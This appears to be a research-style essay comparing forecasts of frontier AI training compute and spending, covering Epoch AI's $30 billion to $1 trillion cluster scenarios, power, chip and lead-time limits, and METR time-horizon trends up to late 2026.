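More recent forecasts about money have also been too low, though by much less. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September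 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

These forecasts cover revenue over one or two years, which is easier to predict than training costs over decades, so they can't show that anyone has become better at making the longer forecasts. They are still relevant to training costs because revenue helps determine how much a developer can spend. Forecasts can also err in the other direction. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd thinks may prove too high.

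## Epoch's 2025 scenarios of $30 billion, $200 billion and $1 trillion

In the Direct Approach, Epoch AI drew its spending ceiling from a distribution two orders of magnitude wide. Its later *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) simplifies this to three spending paths to 2030. The paper is mainly about regulation. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", so regulators want to know how many models will exceed such thresholds. To estimate that number, Epoch AI first had to project the largest training run of each year and what developers would spend on it.

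Epoch's figures for 2030 are $30 billion in a conservative scenario, $200 billion in a median one and $1 trillion in an aggressive one. Each is the cost of acquiring the single cluster that hosts the largest run, including the chips, the rest of the servers, the switches and the cables, but not the building. A six-month run uses up about 16% of a cluster's value, so the amortised costs would be roughly $5 billion, $32 billion and $160 billion. Even the run on the trillion-dollar cluster would cost less than Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, and the run in the conservative scenario would cost close to the $5.6 billion on Cotra's path for 2030.

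### The reasons for each path

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints within two years. Developers finish the clusters they are already building and then stop scaling up. Epoch AI estimated that those clusters cost around $10 billion each, and that one due to have 400,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2026 would cost $17 billion. Investment reaches $30 billion by 2030 and stays there. Epoch AI expected a plateau rather than a fall because training compute had grown for 15 years and companies had announced large building plans.

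For its median scenario, Epoch AI estimated that investment had been roughly tripling each year, saw AI revenue growing at a similar pace, and expected both trends to continue until 2030. After that, shortages of power and chips slow investment growth to 20% a year.

In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy and earn trillions of dollars within a decade. Developers also find ways around red tape and build faster than expected. Epoch AI cites as precedent a US executive order that opened federal land to AI infrastructure. After 2030, limits on power slow growth to 30% a year.

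Only the conservative path has a strict ceiling. The $200 billion cluster grows 20% a year to reach $1.2 trillion by 2040, and the $1 trillion cluster grows 30% a year to reach $14 trillion by the same year. Epoch AI considers its model less reliable after 2030, and the later growth rates are best read as placeholders.

### From the cost of a cluster to the size of a run

Epoch AI converts investment into compute with three factors:

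training compute = cluster cost × FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run

The second factor starts from Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI dates the chip to July 2023, ten months after its launch, because developers need time to train and publish models on a new chip. Its peak speed is between 9.9×10¹⁴ and 2.0×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, depending on the number format, and Epoch AI assumes 20–60% utilisation. An H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the server and network. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give 4.9×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for $34,000, or 1.4×10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar.

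Chips then get 1.4 times faster each year and somewhat more expensive, so price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year. By the start of 2030 a dollar buys 7.9×10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Runs last 100 days in 2025 and lengthen by about 13% a year, which gives 184 days, or 1.6×10⁷ seconds, in 2030. For the median scenario:

$200 billion × 7.9×10¹⁰ × 1.6×10⁷ ≈ 2.5×10²⁹ FLOP

The same calculation for the start of 2025, with Epoch AI's starting cost of $3 billion, gives 5.5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is almost exactly what Grok 4 used, so the inputs seem reasonable. The next table gives the results for all three scenarios. The growth rates and run sizes are reconstructed from the stated inputs.

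| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster cost in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Growth in cost, 2025–2030 | 1.6 times a year | 2.3 times a year | 3.2 times a year |
| Growth in compute, 2025–2030 | 2.3 times a year | 3.4 times a year | 4.7 times a year |
| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 4×10²⁸ | 2.5×10²⁹ | 1.2×10³⁰ |
| Growth in cost after 2030 | None | 20% a year | 30% a year |

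The median scenario is slower than the trend it is meant to extend. At 3 times a year, $3 billion would grow to about $730 billion in five years. Epoch AI also describes the median scenario as sustaining the historical growth in compute of 4.6 times a year, but a $200 billion cluster implies growth of only 3.4 times a year. The aggressive scenario, at 4.7 times a year, continues the trend. If past growth lasts until 2030, a cluster would therefore cost closer to $1 trillion than to $200 billion, and Epoch AI's median is better described as a forecast of a moderate slowdown.

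If training runs stop getting longer after 2030, compute grows by a factor of 1.56 a year in the median scenario, 1.69 in the aggressive one and 1.3 in the conservative one. A tenfold increase then takes about five, four and nine years, respectively. Before 2030, it takes less than two years in the median scenario.

### How Epoch AI chose the levels

Epoch AI used the past trend, the announced clusters and forecasts by its own staff. On 24 March 2025, 13 staff members forecast the investment in the largest training run of 2028 and the number of models that would come close to the largest run in 2027. The chosen paths roughly match the average forecasts. This is a weak check, because the staff knew the same trends as the people who drew the paths.

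A check on electricity changed the numbers more. Each of the three levels applies to a single cluster, but many developers train models in the same year, and together they need far more hardware. Epoch AI added up the compute of every notable model in its projection, calculated how many of the best chips, running all year, could supply it, and estimated how much power those chips would draw. The preliminary scenarios required too much power in 2030, so Epoch AI cut the median cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive one from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion.

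After the cut, training needs about 50 GW in the median scenario, half of the roughly 100 GW that Epoch AI expected AI data centres worldwide to have by 2030. The aggressive scenario needs 700 GW, about equal to the highest estimate of total demand in a report by the think tank RAND, so nearly all of that power would have to go to training. The hardware for all the models would cost up to $13 trillion, more than a tenth of world output. Epoch AI called this plausible but unlikely.

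A $1 trillion cluster is the largest that fits under an upper-end estimate of available power, given how many other models also need power. The aggressive scenario has 56 models a year that use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with 11 in the median scenario, so its total hardware bill is thirteen times the cost of its largest cluster. If the same investment boom involved only three such models a year, as in the conservative scenario, the original $2 trillion cluster would have fit easily within the power estimate. Epoch AI paired high investment with many competitors because it wanted the highest plausible number of models. Estimating the largest plausible single run would instead mean pairing high investment with few competitors, which would raise the ceiling.

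Pilz and colleagues estimated that the $200 billion cluster in their own projection for 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 GW of power, more than any existing industrial site uses. They suggested that companies might spread a training run over several locations.

### Why the spending path matters little at 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI needs three inputs besides the size of the largest run to estimate how many models exceed each compute threshold. The first is how many notable models appear each year, where "notable" covers models that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. For 2030 the number is 68, 162 or 310, depending on the scenario. The second is how many of these models come within a factor of ten of the largest run's compute (3, 11 or 56). The third is how compute was distributed among models from 2010 to 2024, relative to the largest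 run of the time. Epoch AI adjusts this distribution to match the second input, draws the year's models from it and counts those above each threshold.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The dates for 10²⁸ fit the reconstruction above. With steady growth, the largest run passes that size in mid-2028 in the $30 billion scenario, spring 2027 in the $200 billion scenario and late 2026 in the $1 trillion scenario, so each is included in the count at the start of the following year.

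Epoch AI also varied one input at a time to see how much each affects the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It describes investment in 2030 as uncertain by a factor of about 300, although $30 billion and $1 trillion are only a factor of 33 apart. Either range is far wider than the factor of 3 to 10 for chips and run length. Yet varying investment changed the count less than varying the total number of models or the shape of the distribution.

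This is because the largest training run in 2030 is almost 400 times the threshold even in the conservative scenario. More investment takes the largest models from hundreds of times the threshold to thousands, but each still counts only once. It raises the count only by pushing some smaller models over the threshold. Doubling the total number of models, by contrast, doubles the number of new models above the threshold.

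In the conservative scenario, a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP is a quarter of the largest run, so only models close to that size can exceed it, and a fourfold cut in spending would leave none. In the aggressive scenario, the largest run is more than 100 times the threshold. A regulator who sets a threshold near the frontier therefore needs to consider spending ceilings, while one who leaves it at 10²⁶ FLOP mostly needs to know how many organisations will be training models.

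The counts are probably too low for models far below the frontier, because those models are less likely to be notable. When Epoch AI wrote, at least 324 models seemed to be above 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate.

Epoch AI tested the method on old data. A version fitted to models up to 2022 predicted the number of new models in 2024 and was off by an average of 5 across four thresholds. A version fitted up to 2019 was off by 8.5. These results are decent and support the counting method, but they don't test the three spending paths, because Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment.

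### Starting from total compute instead

A month earlier, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, had projected the compute available for all AI work and then divided it among models. This method treats the largest training run as a share of the total, so it doesn't require a separate projection of spending on that run.

The total grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. That factor is a weighted average of 6.3, the past growth in the compute of known models, and 3.4, the rate from the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, with three times as much weight on the 3.4. Kumar and Manning call the weighting subjective. The 3.4 comes partly from AI's share of suitable chips growing by half each year. At that rate the share grows fivefold in four years, so this source of growth can't last much beyond 2028, when their forecast ends.

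Training of released models gets 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The 40% looks high, since final runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but the projection gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, against 24 in Epoch AI's data. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. GPT-3 took 46% of the known total in 2020, and Minerva took 15% in 2022. The remaining training compute is divided according to a pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times larger receive about ten times as much compute in total, so around 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

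| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI, median scenario | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 | 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| End of 2028 | | 81 (45–148) |
| End of 2029 | 235 | |

Kumar and Manning's projection nearly matches Epoch AI's for 2026, then falls behind, eventually by about a year. The difference matters more at higher thresholds. Their median projection has no models above 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027 and three at the end of 2028. Even their 95th percentile has none above 10²⁹ FLOP by then, while the largest run on Epoch AI's aggressive path passes that size in the first half of that year.

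In Epoch AI's method, a larger top run means that someone spent more, so the whole distribution moves up. Kumar and Manning hold the total fixed, so a larger top run leaves less for everyone else. In their worked example with 10³⁰ FLOP to divide, about 56 models fit into each factor-of-ten band if the largest takes 5%, but only five or six if it takes 50%. Both effects are real, and which one dominates depends on whether the money for a record run is new or taken from other projects. If the industry's total spending reaches a limit first, Kumar and Manning's method is the better guide, because a developer can then spend more only by taking a larger share.

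The method also gives a nearly constant number of models close to the frontier, with a median of 14–16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. A threshold defined relative to the largest run would so cover a similar number of models under almost any spending ceiling.

Kumar and Manning checked the model against 2020–2023, and all the observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. This test is weaker than it sounds, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years and some intervals were very wide. For models above 10²³ FLOP by 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the true number was 54.

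### The scenarios against clusters in late 2026

The largest known AI data centre at the end of November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 MW and has the performance of almost 1.5 million H100s. A fair comparison with the scenarios has to exclude the cost of the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, servers and networks account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt. The table uses $26 billion per gigawatt to estimate the cost of four sites and compares them with the steady growth paths from $3 billion at the start of 2025.

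| Site | Power of computing equipment | Hardware cost | Median path | Aggressive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,246 MW | $32 billion | $15 billion | $28 billion |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), November 2026 | 1,037 MW | $27 billion | $15 billion | $28 billion |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), November 2026 | 824 MW | $21 billion | $15 billion | $28 billion |
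| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), planned for May 2028 | 2,263 MW | $59 billion | $51 billion | $150 billion |

Colossus 2 has already passed the $30 billion that the conservative scenario allows for 2030, and it is slightly above the aggressive path. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the whole site, including buildings, had cost $9.1 billion by October 2025 and $35.8 billion by June 2026. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Dividing the hardware cost by 1.4 still leaves $23 billion, well above the median path.

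The comparison can overstate the hardware used for a single training run, though, because a data centre is not necessarily one training cluster. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. If half of it were used for a single run, that run's hardware would cost $16 billion, about the same as on the median path.

The lead over the median path also seems likely to shrink. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, but in June 2026 it expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. When the largest planned site by power, described in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, is finished in 2028, its hardware cost will be only a little above the median path and far below the aggressive one. The largest cluster would then have to grow by a factor of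 2.1 a year to reach $200 billion by the start of 2030, which is slower than the median path, and by a factor of 5.6 a year to reach $1 trillion. A trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 therefore now looks very unlikely unless developers link many sites together.

Unlike the data centres, known training runs are behind even the conservative path. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run in July 2026 was Grok 4, at 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Assuming steady growth, the conservative path reaches about 2×10²⁷ FLOP by that date, and the median path 3.5×10²⁷. Secrecy may explain the whole gap. But developers may also be using the new machines mainly to serve customers and run experiments, in which case the cost of the largest cluster is becoming a poor guide to the size of the largest run. Existing hardware could support a much larger run. At 25% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over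 five months if it did nothing else.

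## Slower growth from construction times, power and company plans

Epoch AI lowered two of its 2025 scenarios because they needed more electricity than seemed likely to be available. Other projections rely on practical limits throughout, without a fixed ceiling in dollars. In these projections, compute grows more slowly because data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build, or because a developer's own plans call for slower growth.

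### The largest run possible by 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run would grow from about 5×10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to 2×10²⁹ in 2030. They estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can obtain 10–40% of the available power or chips.

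| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Hardware for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ | $10–300 billion |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | $100 billion to $5 trillion |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | $60 billion to $200 trillion |
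| Latency | Not a supply limit | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | $3–100 trillion |

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a three-month run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion, and the costs in the last column all scale from that single estimate. A run with the same compute that lasts twice as long needs half as much hardware.

Their estimate for power starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4×10²⁵ FLOP and 27 MW. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. They expected that by 2030 chips would do 4 times as much computation per watt, switching to 8-bit numbers would double that, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 GW. They expected US data centres to have 90 GW by 2030, of which other uses would take 60 GW. If the leading developer held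 a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have 8 GW.

The main bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the memory itself. Sevilla and colleagues expected production to grow by 30–100% a year. Their median estimate was 100 million H100 equivalents for a single training run, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP.

The data limit follows from a rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) for each of its parameters:

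training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 7.5×10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video raise the limit, but nobody knows how well they substitute for text, so the estimated range for the limit spans more than three orders of magnitude. Models could also generate their own training data, but Sevilla and colleagues thought this might roughly double the compute needed.

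Latency limits how many batches of data a model can process in a training run of fixed length, because the model processes batches one after another and each takes a minimum time to pass through all the layers.

Sevilla and colleagues considered all four limits together and concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. They found that developers would reach the limit on power first and the limit on chips second. A run of that size is close to the largest in Epoch AI's median scenario of 2025, which also assumed a $200 billion cluster. Runs at the upper ends of the ranges would cost trillions of dollars, so a developer would probably run out of money before reaching them. Near the lower ends, a shortage of power or chips could stop a developer that still had money.

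### What has changed since 2024

Data centre power has grown faster than Sevilla and colleagues assumed. *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026, on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, Huxiu) collects estimates that US data centres now use about 60 GW and that another 57–90 GW is under construction. Finishing these projects would bring the total to 120–150 GW in about 2028, well above the 90 GW that Sevilla and colleagues expected for 2030. If other uses still take 60 GW and one run can use 26% of the rest, as in their calculation, the largest run could use 16–23 GW. At the efficiency they expected for 2030, that is enough for 5×10²⁹ to 8×10²⁹ FLOP.

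Politics has become a bigger obstacle. Texas froze grid connections and air permits for data centres in August 2026, and the newly elected governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have promised pauses or conditions on new projects. At least 21 large American projects fell through between July and early November, almost as many as in all of 2025. Huxiu considers an extreme case in which no project still at the planning stage goes ahead. US capacity would then stop growing at 120–150 GW, so even a nationwide freeze would leave enough power for a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

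The freeze would affect later growth more. Huxiu estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, would grow about sixfold a year instead of 12- to 15-fold. Huxiu gets this figure by multiplying a twofold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a threefold gain from algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues found that computation per watt had improved by a factor of only 1.28 a year, which would lower the estimate to about fourfold.

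Construction delays are also affecting spending forecasts. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast partly because of delays to 5.8 GW of US data-centre capacity, which is 6–10% of what is under construction. The article also cites tighter financing and slower growth in AI developers' revenue.

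The supply of chips looks better than it did in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by about the end of 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that this total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Additions to the total have grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). In 2023 they grew about sixfold. If additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total will fall towards the same rate.

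On that path, the world would have about 680 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2029. A developer that used 26% of them for one run would have about 175 million, well above the 2024 median of 100 million. But chip performance per dollar is growing by only 1.49 times a year, so spending on chips would have to grow by 1.7 times a year, reaching nearly five times its 2026 level by 2029. Whether developers get that many chips therefore depends on how much investors will fund as well as how many chips factories can make.

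### A year of delay for every tenfold rise

A limit for 2030 doesn't say how quickly the industry can approach it. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI address this in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). They define lead time as the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, and argue that it gets longer as projects grow:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
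|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises by roughly a year for every tenfold rise in investment. Edelman and Ho expect this to slow growth because investors can't be sure of the returns. An investor who was certain that AI would pay off could fund a thousandfold expansion at once. In practice, investors are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the products earn and then decide about the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer for that information.

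Their example is OpenAI, which in 2025 had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by 2.2 times a year (0.342 orders of magnitude). At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth in late 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. Adding one year to the schedule for every tenfold rise would delay it by less than two years, to 2032, and growth would simply continue at a constant 1.8 times a year. To get 2035, the delays have to accumulate. If x is the number of orders of magnitude by which OpenAI's compute has grown since 2025, the expansion that used to take one year has to take 1 + x years:

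growth in orders of magnitude a year = 0.342 ÷ (1 + x)

Adding up the time at each level gives the number of years needed to reach x:

years = (x + x²/2) ÷ 0.342

A trillion dollars is 1.82 orders of magnitude above $15 billion, so it takes 10.2 years, which matches the 2035 date. The formula is a reconstruction, and it gives this path:

| Middle of | Value at the old growth rate | Value with lead times | Growth factor a year at that date |
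|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $15 billion | $15 billion | 2.20 |
| 2026 | $33 billion | $30 billion | 1.84 |
| 2028 | $160 billion | $84 billion | 1.57 |
| 2030 | $770 billion | $190 billion | 1.45 |
| 2035 | $40 trillion | $950 billion | 1.33 |
| 2040 | Over $2,000 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 1.26 |

Growth keeps slowing, but compute never reaches a maximum. The growth rate (in orders of magnitude) falls to half its starting value after the first tenfold rise, a third after the second and a quarter after the third. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate would eventually fall to zero. By 2050 the lead-time path reaches $27 trillion, so a long projection would still need some limit on what the economy can pay.

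Edelman and Ho are unsure how much lead times grow. Their main rule is a year for each tenfold rise, but they also consider 8 months and mention that the true figure might be 4. OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in mid-2032 if the figure is 4 months and in early 2034 if it is 8. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although 1–2 years is more typical, and developers can start applying for permits before they have all the money.

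The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. By Epoch AI's figures, compute spending is still tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, faster than the 2.2 times a year that Edelman and Ho started from. If the same rule were applied to OpenAI from the $50 billion it has committed for 2026, with a starting growth rate of 3 times a year, its spending would reach a trillion dollars at the beginning of 2031, more than four years earlier than in the original example. The lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence against the rule, because developers arranged much of the compute they are using in 2026 a year or two ago, but the starting rate was clearly too low.

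The rule applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. Edelman and Ho thought training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could use a larger share of their compute for training.

### Longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips

Training compute has also been growing because runs last longer, and they can't keep getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020, while the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that if each model's hardware had run for exactly one year, training compute would have grown by a factor of only 3.2 a year.

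The two trend lines meet in March 2029, when the typical frontier run would last a year. Epoch AI thinks much longer runs are unlikely, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. After March 2029, compute would grow by 3.2 times a year unless developers expanded their hardware faster. If runs of up to three years made sense, the lines would meet in 2031.

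The limit could also come sooner. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, with rapid progress in hardware and algorithms and rising investment, no run should last longer than six months. If training runs took 100 days at the start of 2025 and their length grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, they would reach six months in the autumn of 2026.

A developer can also train larger models by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. The 3.2 is the growth in computing power used for each run. If the world's total computing power grows by 2.5 times a year, the share used by the largest run has to rise by 28% a year. (Epoch AI also gives a figure of 2.4 for growth in the computing power of frontier runs, which would need no rise in share but doesn't fit its own trend line.)

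The share of the world's AI chips used by one training run can probably grow more than training time can. If Grok 4 trained for 100 days at 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak speed, it needed about 145,000 H100 equivalents, less than 2% of the world's total in mid-2025. Sevilla and colleagues' central estimate is that one run could use 26%. The share would take about ten years to rise from 2% to that level if it grew by 28% a year. But the leading developers already hold much more than 2%, so one of them could make most of this increase at once by diverting chips from other work.

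As each source of growth runs out, compute grows more slowly:

| What has stopped | Growth in compute a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 1.5 years |
| Runs getting longer | 3.2 | 2.0 years |
| Share of the world's chips rising | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Spending rising | 1.49 | 5.8 years |

Even with no ceiling on spending, the first two changes would cut annual growth in compute by about half. A forecaster who extends the 4.8 figure until spending reaches a hard cap would therefore overestimate compute in the years before the cap.

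### OpenAI's forecast and the length of tasks

OpenAI's plans also include a slowdown. In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported the company's forecast of its compute spending to 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted the forecast into FLOP, assuming that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In the converted forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue in later years and estimated how much the slowdown would delay progress in AI.

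Their measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, doubled about every 7 months.

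Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, because only then do the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, this gives:

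growth rate of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, ε must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the logarithm of the horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as the logarithm of compute. For the horizon to double every 7 months, compute would then have to multiply by 3.8 each year, which is close to the measured trend.

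They tested whether ε is constant in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but use much the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizons, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were estimated indirectly from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off slightly for the largest models.

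Under OpenAI's forecast, models reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because models reach that level later and more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. These dates suggest that the horizon grows only about a quarter as fast after 2028. If horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth, compute would then grow about 1.4-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide with no increase in spending. This estimate is rough because the dates are given only to the year.

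The delays get longer if returns to compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed ε to fall as models grow, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

All of these results depend on the assumption that algorithmic progress is limited by compute for experiments and not by the amount of research labour, human or AI. The assumption excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, but not AI researchers, to their model. The number of human researchers at OpenAI has grown by 1.6 times a year. With them included, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

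### Horizons that double every 3.6 months

Time horizons have since grown much faster. METR (2026) estimated in January that they had doubled every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3 times on the old trend.

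Under the original proportionality, compute would have to grow by almost 14 times a year to produce this horizon growth. Chips improve by 1.49 times a year per dollar, so at current spending growth, compute grows by about 4.5 times a year at OpenAI and 6 times at Anthropic. The horizon is therefore growing 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, up from 0.89 times. Whitfill and colleagues' derivation assumes steady horizon growth, so it doesn't hold for the newer data. Slower compute growth could still slow horizon growth, but the size of the effect depends on why the ratio rose.

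It may have risen because developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. The boost would then be temporary, like the one from longer training runs, and the old proportionality might return when it ends. METR's November figure does not yet show this happening.

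AI may also be doing more of the research, which Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to have this effect.

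The formula in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives a rough idea of how much this could explain. With compute growing 4.5 times a year and human staff 1.6 times, it predicts that horizons double every 8 months. If AI also made researchers ten times as productive over a year, the doubling time would fall to 4.9 months, which accounts for about half of the extra growth. The calculation combines OpenAI's parameters with an estimate for Anthropic, and the formula describes steady growth, so the result shows only that AI labour is large enough to matter.

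If AI labour is the main cause, a spending slowdown in 2028 would delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues expect. But experiments still need compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, though compute could still become the bottleneck later.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain the faster doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, including uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

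The best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so at the current pace they would reach month-long tasks in the autumn of 2027. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter, they would reach them around the beginning of 2028. Either way, they would get there by about the time OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, and the four-year delay at 50% reliability would largely disappear.

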